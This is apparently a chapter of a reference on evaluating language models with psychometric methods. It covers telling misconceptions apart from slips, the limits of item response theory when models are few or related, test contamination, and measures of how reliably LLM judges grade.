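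Wrong options that are most popular at intermediate scores may be less rare on tests with carefully chosen distractors. Stewart, Drury and colleagues plotted the answers of three large groups of physics students to the Force Concept Inventory and found this pattern in a significant number of the wrong options. An easy way to check for such distractors in a benchmark, before fitting any model, is to plot each option's share of the answers against the total score.

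García-Pérez's argument applies directly to the 101 per cent figure, which Fei and colleagues calculated from the NRM part of their model. It applies less to their predictions of held-back responses, because they checked those against the language models' actual responses. Wrong answers therefore seem to carry extra information, but the amount is uncertain.

Fei and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, so their curves show which options a model prefers before it reasons. A model that would pick £125 at once might reject it after working through the two discounts. Some commercial systems reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, and the researchers gave any option missing from that list a probability of zero.

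For a reasoning model, an evaluator could instead ask each question several times with the options shuffled and record the final choices. This would take more compute, and curves fitted to immediate answers might not apply.

The statistical model also has only one dimension of ability. If one language model is good at algebra and another at law, a single number can't describe both, and a distractor that the first tends to choose may get a misleading slope. The 189 language models are also not fully independent respondents, because many belong to the same families.

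## Deciding whether a wrong answer shows a misconception

A model that chooses £125 for the £250 coat may have added the two percentages. It may also have guessed, misread the question or made a slip that happened to end at the same figure. Calling the error a misconception implies a prediction: the model will make the same mistake on other items that need the same idea. Five kinds of evidence support that claim:

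- The model gives the same wrong answer when the evaluator repeats the question.
- It does so wherever that answer appears among the options.
- It does so when the question has new wording but the same meaning.
- It makes the corresponding error on new items that need the same idea.
- Its written working contains the faulty idea.

Testing a model on new items is the check least likely to produce a match by chance, because a faulty rule predicts a different wrong answer for each one. Some of the new items should be controls that the faulty rule doesn't affect, such as a problem with only one discount. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to hold one misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong, and solved fewer problems correctly as a result. If a model fails the controls, its fault is broader than the proposed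 misconception suggests.

Published lists of misconceptions don't always meet this standard. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) read the answers from five models that scored 60 per cent or less, grouped the recurring errors and listed 51 misconceptions. Some are definite false ideas, such as the belief that HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, stops attackers from planting malicious scripts in a page. Others, such as vague reasoning about a type of attack, are only weak answers. The procedure didn't include retesting each error on new questions, so the list is better treated as a set of hypotheses.

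### Why repetition is not enough

When a class of students agrees on one wrong option, that is a useful first sign of a shared misconception. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure the agreement with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the class that chose distractor *i*. Suppose 4 of 20 students answer correctly. The entropy is 0.26 if the other 16 all choose the same distractor, and 1.86 if they split evenly among four distractors, as they would tend to if they were guessing randomly.

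Diener and colleagues tried the measure on a mechanics test whose common misconceptions were already known from interviews. On the items with the most concentrated errors, most wrong answers were the option linked to the known misconception. Other researchers had already flagged the items with the most scattered errors as unreliable. Diener and colleagues recommend the measure as a quick way to choose which items to investigate, not as a diagnosis.

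Agreement on the same wrong answer is weaker evidence of a misconception when it comes from sixteen runs of one model than from sixteen students, because the students each reached the answer separately, while the runs all come from a single respondent that may make the same guess every time.

Missing information can also cause repeated errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models about documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list. When asked whether a distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without that definition and correctly with it.

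On 761 questions about made-up business vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong answers at its first attempt. It repeated 93 of them in all ten further attempts, as a respondent with a fixed false idea might. But supplying the source's definition corrected 209 of the 229. Asking the model to define the term itself barely helped, since it corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. An evaluator who suspects a problem with a word should therefore supply its meaning rather than ask whether the model can define it. On familiar words with new meanings, the model's stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones slightly worse than chance.

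Definitions don't explain everything. In real contracts, supplying them corrected only about half of the errors.

### The relativity inventory

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) examine models' wrong answers in unusual detail. Their test has 21 multiple-choice items on how motion appears to moving observers. The items were unpublished at the time, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers gave each item to three models 30 times, as an image of the English translation, and compared the models' results with those of 267 first-year physics students in Trento.

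The average scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 73 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 62 per cent for the students. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode because they could not otherwise control how random its answers were. With reasoning on, it averaged 85 to 86 per cent.

Each model had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an option. The researchers checked all 1,890 responses, including the right ones, for three kinds of error. A visual error is a wrong description of the picture, a reasoning error is wrong physics, and a coordination error is a choice that doesn't follow from the model's own working. Flash's few wrong answers all came from visual errors. Pro's were also mainly visual, with some faulty physics on two items. GPT-5.2 made all three kinds, as these five items show:

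| Situation | GPT-5.2 right | Its main wrong option | Students' main wrong option | Main type of error | GPT-5.2 right with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crossing a river, seen from a boat | 0% | C (100%) | B (9%) | Visual | 13% |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | 7% | E (93%) | A (30%) | Visual | 90% |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | 3% | A (70%) | C (24%) | Visual | 13% |
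| Pendulum in free fall | 60% | B (40%) | A (27%) | Reasoning and coordination | 100% |
| Orbital motion | 43% | D (57%) | A (10%) | Reasoning | 93% |

In one diagram question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it. Seen from the boat, the drone also drifts backwards, so it moves faster relative to the boat than to the bank, whatever the two speeds are. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. It probably misread the diagram rather than misunderstood relative motion, because it described the drone as flying partly along the river, and its physics was correct for that picture. An evaluator could test this by stating in words that the drone flies at right angles to the boat's path.

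The pendulum and orbit errors did involve faulty physics, but they almost disappeared when GPT-5.2 could reason before answering. So they don't show a stable false idea either, at least not one that persists when the model reasons carefully.

The wording of one item nearly led to a false diagnosis of a misconception. The English translation used "comoving", which has a specialised sense in relativity theory, for an Italian phrase that means attached to the body. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97 per cent of runs, although 87 per cent of students got the item right. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", the model's accuracy rose to 80 per cent. Both Gemini models were always right with either word. More runs with the original wording would only have strengthened the apparent evidence for a misconception.

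Tufino and colleagues conclude that models converge on one wrong option while students spread their errors more widely. On four of the five items in the table, all of GPT-5.2's wrong answers were the same option. But the study compares 30 runs of one model with 267 different people, who would probably vary more even if each were perfectly consistent. The statistical test behind the conclusion also includes right answers, so a model counts as concentrated just because it is nearly always right.

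The options the models chose are better evidence that their errors differ from students'. A model made at least one error on an item in 20 cases, and its most common wrong option matched the students' in seven of them. In nine of the 20 cases, the model chose the same wrong option in at least 40 per cent of its answers, and that option was never the students' most common wrong choice.

### Whether models make students' mistakes

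Other studies disagree about whether models choose the same wrong options as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found that when models answer incorrectly, they often choose the wrong option most popular with students. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) found that models' probabilities are poor predictors of which distractors attract people. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models played students of different abilities, and the simulated classes often preferred different wrong options from real classes.

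| Study | Items | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3,202, six subjects | Wrong answers that match the students' favourite, choosing by letter | 49–59% | 33% by chance |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | The same, scoring the text of each option | 39–44% | 33% by chance |
| Säuberli and colleagues | 1,053 in reading, history and economics | Closeness to the full spread of students' answers | Rarely better than the comparison | Equal weight on every distractor |
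| Acquaye and colleagues | 631 in mathematics | Items on which simulated and real students share a favourite wrong option | 31–47% | 33% by chance with four options, 25% with five |

On a four-option item, random guessing among the three wrong answers would pick any given one 33 per cent of the time. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 25 per cent because they counted the correct answer as a possible wrong answer. Measured against 33 per cent, their weakest models did no better than guessing.

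Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' study, the match rose only from 52 per cent for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59 per cent for one with 72 billion. Säuberli and colleagues tested models across the same range of sizes, many from the same families, and found that smaller ones were no better at predicting distractors.

The choice of measure explains more of the difference between the two findings. When Liu and colleagues scored the text of each option separately instead of letting the model choose a letter, the match fell by 8 to 17 percentage points for the same models and items. Säuberli and colleagues also used letters, but their measure depended on how answers were split among all the distractors. Suppose the students who get an item wrong split 46, 31 and 23 per cent among its three distractors. A model that always picks the first one matches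 the students' most common wrong answer every time, but an equal three-way split is much closer to what the students did. Both findings can therefore be true.

Option order may also contribute. Säuberli and colleagues averaged over four orders, while Liu and colleagues report no reordering, so some of Liu and colleagues' matches could reflect a preference for certain answer letters. The simulated classes differ in another way, because a model pretending to be a weak student may invent errors it would not otherwise make.

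These results can't show whether subject explains the gap between the studies, because Liu and colleagues don't separate their matches by subject. In Säuberli and colleagues' tests, only a few very large models clearly beat the equal-weight comparison, and they did so on reading items for lower-intermediate learners of English. The simulated classes matched real ones best on measurement and worst on algebra, though with many exceptions.

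Models do seem to have a modest tendency to choose distractors that are popular with students, at least when models of this generation pick a letter immediately, but it is too weak to use for diagnosis. A model may choose the students' most common wrong answer for a different reason than they do, or choose another wrong answer because of a misconception that students don't share.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

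A right answer can also come from a misconception, as with the lucky response to the first coat problem. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, looked for such cases in 20,964 students' responses to 15 questions on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each student chose an option and wrote a short explanation. Right answers with a misconception made up 1.6 per cent of all responses and about one in 40 of the right answers.

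One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3, so a grader can detect the fault from the second question without interpreting the student's explanation.

Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71 per cent of these hidden misconceptions, because their numbers allowed a faulty method to give the correct answer. Much of the problem therefore comes from the choice of numbers, and the 1.6 per cent figure is weak evidence about other tests or about language models.

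Hidden misconceptions are difficult to find by reading explanations. The best of three models, Gemma 4 26B, caught 84 per cent of those in a test set but also wrongly flagged 18 per cent of sound answers. Because sound answers are far more common, there were about eight false alarms for every real case. Without a description of the expected method, the model wrongly flagged 25 per cent of sound answers. Imran and Bulathwela propose a separate category for explanations too brief to judge, and a follow-up question before involving a teacher. No students have yet answered their follow-up questions. An evaluator grading a language model can ask it one immediately.

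*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' right answers with unsound working into six types. Only some of them suggest a misconception. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 applies a false rule that happens to work here but fails on most other fractions. Checking three cases and declaring a pattern proved is poor rigour, though the pattern may be true. In a "miracle step", the right answer appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

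The researchers also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions for which a small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning. GPT-5's working was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers (14 per cent), and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25 (48 per cent). These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the 32 for this fault.

Miracle steps also show why written reasoning can't prove what caused an answer. Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent for the other types. Sixty-four attempts is a lot, but on a competition with answers from 0 to 999, that many random guesses would include the right answer only 6 per cent of the time. The model could apparently reach many answers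 without the steps it wrote, perhaps because it had memorised the answers.

An error in the working may also have no effect on the answer. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture of the frictionless slope in 23 of 30 responses and still answered correctly every time, because the detail it got wrong mattered only to one of the other options.

### A decision procedure

An evaluator can combine these tests in the following order:

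1. **Check the question.** Confirm the key, define any word that could have a special meaning, and put the content of any picture into words. If the error disappears, it came from the wording or the picture.
2. **Repeat it in every option order.** If the wrong answers scatter, treat them as guesses or slips.
3. **Reword it.** *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats a right answer to one wording and a wrong answer to an equivalent one as a sign of unstable knowledge, which is a different fault from a misconception.
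4. **Predict the errors on new items.** Write down the suspected rule and the wrong answer it gives for each new item before running any of them. Leave out the options, and include controls.
5. **Test the written explanation.** If the working blames a particular step, supply that step correctly and see whether the answer changes.
6. **Name the error narrowly.** The label should cover only the kinds of item on which the error appeared.

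A right answer with suspicious working can go straight to step 4, with new items on which the suspected rule gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a model usually chooses £125 for the £250 coat, and its working says that 20 and 30 per cent make 50 per cent off. The question has no picture or unusual terms, and the key is correct. The evaluator then gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

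| Test | Correct answer | Answer from adding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original item, options rotated | £140 | £125 | £125 in 17 of 20 runs |
| Three rewordings | £140 | £125 | £125 in 25 of 30 |
| £400 bicycle, cuts of 10% and 40% | £216 | £200 | £200 in 9 of 10 |
| Town of 10,000 grows by 10%, then 20% | 13,200 | 13,000 | 13,000 in 8 of 10 |
| £200 share rises by 50%, then falls by 50% | £150 | £200 | £150 in 9 of 10 |
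| Control: £250 coat, one cut of 30% | £175 | £175 | £175 in 10 of 10 |
| Original item, with the £200 price after the first cut supplied | £140 | £125 | £140 in 10 of 10 |

The error persists after repetition, reordering and rewording, and the rule correctly predicts the wrong answers for the bicycle and the town. The control rules out a general weakness with percentages. The error disappears when the model is given the price after the first cut, which fits its written explanation that it combines the percentages before calculating any price.

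The evaluator can therefore say that this model tends to add successive percentage changes when both go in the same direction. The share price item doesn't support a broader claim. The model may handle a rise followed by a fall correctly, or it may only recognise a well-known puzzle. Testing a less familiar pair, such as a rise of 30 per cent and then a fall of 20 per cent, would help the evaluator tell which.

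## Checking that the models tested can support the statistics

An evaluator can look for a misconception in a single model, but needs many respondents to estimate an item's difficulty, its thresholds or the slope of each option. The standard methods also assume that respondents answer independently and come from a defined population, such as all the sixth-graders in a country.

AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,871 items, but with responses from only 12 models. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but they are not a random sample, and many are slight modifications of the same few base models. An item's estimated difficulty and discrimination therefore describe how it behaves for the particular models in the data.

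*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* finds in simulations that the error in item estimates falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Adding items mainly improves the estimates of ability. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. It found that traditional fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

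### Repeated runs do not add respondents

Running each model several times looks like an easy way to get more data. Suppose ten models attempt the coat problem five times each. Six of them are right every time and four are wrong every time, so 30 of the 50 responses are correct:

| Responses treated as | Share correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 respondents | 60% | 6.9 points |
| 10 respondents | 60% | 15.5 points |

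The second row is right because the last four runs of each model added nothing to the first. The 50 responses provide a lot of information about these ten models, but they are no more useful than ten responses for predicting how an eleventh model might do.

Real models vary a little between runs. If runs of the same model have a correlation of ρ, then *R* runs are worth

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

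independent responses. With ρ = 0.744, five runs are worth 1.26, and the 50 responses are worth about 13 respondents.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlation as the median on 99 coding problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. The paper estimates how many separate problems the runs were worth, not how many separate models, so the correlation is only a rough guide here. Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting scores on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the paper's leaderboard were too close to separate. The models ran at a low temperature, which limits randomness, and a higher one would probably lower the correlation.

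### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models may not be fully separate respondents either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

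On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement between two models on their errors, and so was sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An evaluator therefore can't rely on developers' names to find all the related models.

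*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a larger overlap still when it tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same distractor 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If the models had made independent errors on equally hard questions, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

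Not all of this agreement is a problem for IRT, which accounts for respondents failing together on hard items. Respondents who answer independently may also choose the same tempting distractor, and the nominal response model allows for that. Faulty questions add to the agreement too. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions were about a resolution that the models hadn't been given, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The statistics go wrong when models agree more than their abilities and the items can explain.

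With only 15 models, Manrique and colleagues treat their own estimates of item difficulty and discrimination as a qualitative guide.

### Is one ability enough?

Most of the statistical models in this reference describe each respondent with a single ability, θ. If a second ability mattered, such as knowledge of tax law, answers to the items that needed it would tend to be right or wrong together, even among AI models with the same θ.

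To check whether the items measure a single ability, an evaluator can correlate every pair of items across the models and calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one pattern. The largest usually reflects overall ability, and a large second one suggests that the scores also depend on something else. Right/wrong marks can produce a fairly large second eigenvalue even when there is only one ability, so the evaluator should compare it with the second eigenvalue of data simulated from a one-ability model.

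Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, applied this check to 24 models and 500 questions from MMLU. The second eigenvalue was too large for one ability to explain, and the excess could easily have been mistaken for knowledge that some models shared and others lacked. Ali then rotated the options so that each correct answer moved to a new letter. The pattern moved with the letter and depended little on the question. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81 per cent of the time in the original order. Without that model, the second eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, which one ability could explain, though a smaller excess remained in another eigenvalue.

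Ali also looked for patterns within a single model. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so if it tends to get certain questions right together in some runs and wrong together in others, the testing procedure must be the cause. Ali found no such pattern when each answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the sampling process. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because the same random numbers pushed many answers towards the same letter. Sharing the worked examples in the prompt also produced a pattern. Evaluators should therefore give each answer its own seed.

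These results don't prove that language models have only one ability. The 24 models were small, and in simulations the test detected a second ability half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

Preferences for certain answers can also matter in a much larger set of models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one navigation task, items with the answer "Yes" and items with the answer "No" formed separate groups because different models did well on each. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but their ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the scores excluded each model's tendency to do better on certain answers.

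Whether one ability can summarize the items also depends on the subject. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the first eigenvalue was 12.7 times the second for high-school psychology, so one ability is a reasonable summary of those items. The ratio was only 1.7 for abstract algebra, which makes a single ability a doubtful summary there.

### Are the items independent?

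IRT also assumes local independence, which the coat rubric's three criteria would violate if an evaluator scored them as separate items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that a language model's lack of memory between items doesn't guarantee this independence. A model will tend to get two items both right or both wrong if they depend on the same obscure fact, even if it answers them in separate sessions.

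The usual check is Yen's Q3 statistic. The evaluator subtracts the predicted probability of success from each mark, then correlates the remainders for each pair of items. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) follows the common practice of examining pairs with a correlation above 0.2 more closely, and uses the content of the items to decide whether to keep both.

The threshold of 0.2 is of little use with few models. With 15 independent respondents, chance alone gives these correlations a standard deviation of about 0.27, so more than a fifth of all pairs would exceed the threshold. The Colombian test has 46,360 pairs of multiple-choice items, and about 10,000 of them would be flagged by chance. With so few models, it is better to read the items and look for shared passages, facts or templates.

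### Do items work the same way for every group?

The third assumption is invariance, which means that respondents of equal ability have the same chance of success on an item, whatever their group. An item that violates it shows differential item functioning (DIF). Test developers find such items by matching respondents from different groups by ability and comparing their results on each item.

One natural way to group language models is by base model. On MMLU's questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band on a chart of estimated ability against the average probability assigned to the correct answer, so two models with the same average could have different estimated abilities depending on their base model.

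Another grouping is by contamination, meaning whether test items were in a model's training data. Suppose the coat item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, and 40 per cent of models at every level of ability have memorised the answer:

| Ability | Chance of success, no leak | Chance of success, 40% memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

A two-parameter curve fitted to the last column has a difficulty of −0.35 and a discrimination of 0.70. The item now looks much easier and is worse at separating strong models from weak ones. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports both effects in contaminated items.

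Contaminated models are hard to compare with clean ones because newer models are both stronger and more likely to have seen the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried grouping models by date, but in the data on 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. So they used published results in which each model had answered both the original items and paraphrases. A model that memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, while a model that can solve the problem should do about equally well on both.

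They calibrated this test on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test items had an advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording, compared with −1.2 points for clean models, which were trained only on legitimate material. Both figures are adjusted for the paraphrases being harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

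The rankings of 47 public models on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But these models are now old, and the method can miss models that trained on paraphrases. It also can't detect contamination that affects all the models equally. A leaderboard's ranking may therefore be sound even when its items look much easier than they are.

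### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to drop near-duplicate models. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four rotations, a weak sign of extra structure remained. It disappeared when he cut the set from 24 models to 19 by keeping only one from each group of close relatives, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, but not when he removed five other models at random. If all 24 had been independent, losing five would have raised the standard errors of the item estimates by about 12 per cent. The actual increase is smaller because the near-duplicates added little information.

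Resampling by family keeps all the models. The evaluator repeatedly draws whole families at random, allowing repeats, and refits the statistics to see how much they change. This usually gives wider, more realistic intervals, but it needs a good number of families. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), a study of systems that predict individual annotators' labels, resampled 16 families of datasets this way. It had only six families of algorithms, too few for reliable resampling, so it left out one family at a time. That shows whether a result depends on one family, but it doesn't give a confidence interval.

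A third option is to pool different kinds of data. Some evaluations record only whether a model was right, while others record the probability it gave to the key. Fractional-response IRT, the method proposed in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fits both with the same two-parameter model. It chooses the abilities and item parameters that maximise the sum, over all responses, of

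$$q\ln\mu+(1-q)\ln(1-\mu)$$

Here μ is the predicted chance of success, and *q* is either the right/wrong mark (1 or 0) or the probability given to the key.

Probabilities are less noisy than right/wrong marks. In simulations that began with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. But in simulations that began with 100 models with probabilities, adding a few scored right or wrong made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

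Pooling also assumes that both kinds of data measure the same thing. A model that gives the key a probability of 0.6 has a *q* of 0.6 in the probability data and 1 in the right/wrong data. For 22 models that appeared in both, the right/wrong data tended to give higher ability estimates. Models that reason before answering may not provide a usable probability.

Finally, evaluators need to refit the item parameters as models improve. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares ability estimates from a short test with estimates from all the items. On a set of science questions, the average error was 0.084 for models held out of the original fit at random, 0.091 for models from a held-out family, and 0.126 for models released after those in the original fit.

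Refitting requires running newer models on every item. It also creates a new ability scale with its own zero and unit, so old and new results aren't comparable until the evaluator links the two scales through models that appear in both fits. Developers eventually withdraw commercial models, so models with public weights are a safer choice for linking the scales.

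## Measuring how reliable the grading is

The statistical models in the earlier sections assume every score is correct, so a grader's mistakes carry over into the estimates of ability and difficulty. For example, if a judge often overlooks the subtraction error in the coat problem, the last point will look easier to earn than it is. An evaluator should therefore check the grading before fitting a model to the scores.

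### How to check a judge

The most important check compares the judge's scores with gold labels, which are scores the evaluator treats as correct. To produce these labels, two people who know the subject independently grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores, then settle their disagreements. Their original scores are worth keeping because they show how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from a judge.

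The sample needs enough failing answers to estimate how often the grader wrongly accepts one. If 90 per cent of answers meet a criterion, 100 labelled answers include only about ten that don't, so a single wrong acceptance moves the estimated rate by about 10 percentage points. The evaluator can label extra answers that are likely to fail, but must then reweight any overall figure to match the usual mix of answers.

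Three cheaper checks find other faults:

- Several judges grade the same answers, which shows whether a score depends on the judge.
- One judge grades the same answers several times, which shows how much its scores vary by chance.
- The judge grades answers whose score is known in advance, such as a blank page and the official solution.

A judge can pass all three checks and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but were among the most influenced by which response came first. Agreement between judges can also be misleading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure for clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

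### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders give the same answer. It can look impressive when nearly every answer passes. Suppose a person and a judge check one criterion in 100 answers:

| | Person: met | Person: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Judge: not met** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them passes 90 per cent of the answers, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieve:

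$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each grader passed only half the answers, the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A judge that passed everything would also agree with this person 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently from kappa. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88. The choice of statistic matters less if the evaluator also reports the errors. The judge in the table accepted half of the answers that failed the criterion, which would be a serious fault in most uses.

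Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so it doesn't suit a scale from 0 to 7. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

*O* is the observed share of answers that get score *i* from one grader and *j* from the other, *E* is the share expected by chance, and *N* is the number of possible scores. With eight scores, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-point gap has a weight of 1.

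The intraclass correlation (ICC) works for any number of graders. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

This version, written ICC(2,1), measures whether graders give the same score, not only whether they put the answers in the same order.

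Both statistics depend on how much the answers differ. Suppose a judge scores every answer exactly one point lower than a person does:

| | Varied answers | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person's scores | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3 |
| Judge's scores | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| ICC | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The judge makes the same error both times, but it looks excellent on the varied answers and mediocre on the similar ones.

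A high agreement score can also hide an error that matters. If the judge deducted a point only from answers in one model's style, that model would look worse than an equally good one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, on ratings with a few ordered levels, such biases still produced false differences between systems too often when weighted kappa or the ICC was 0.90. The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. The paper therefore recommends always correcting judge scores with some human labels.

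### Lin's exam experiment

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used all three of the checks that need fewer resources. The test had 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects and ranging from short answers to essays. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of official answers. The same six configurations then each graded all eight sets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

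The blank answers always got zero. The official answers, which existed for 16 of the questions, averaged 99 per cent of full marks. For the model-written answers, 95.6 per cent of the variance in scores came from differences between answers and 0.2 per cent from some judges being stricter overall. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers higher or lower. These figures use the average of each judge's three gradings, which removes some random variation. With a single grading, the ICC was 0.92.

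Extra reasoning improved Luna's own answers by 14.3 per cent of full marks. But it changed the judges' average grade by less than 1 per cent, and the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same grades. Panels of two and six judges had the same average ICC, though a larger panel somewhat reduced the risk of choosing an unusually poor pair.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions:

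| Given to the judges | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the rubric's criteria and levels had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and raised the scores they gave by 7.4 per cent of full marks. The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether the judges could work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question and a civics question, their scores separated the six sets of answers as well as before, but on questions that needed the official answer, the differences between sets shrank to about a third of their original size. Without the official answer, extra reasoning also made the judges more accurate, if their scores under the full rubric are taken as correct.

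These results are based on few questions. Three of the 12 had no official answer, and the judges graded each answer only once in this part of the experiment.

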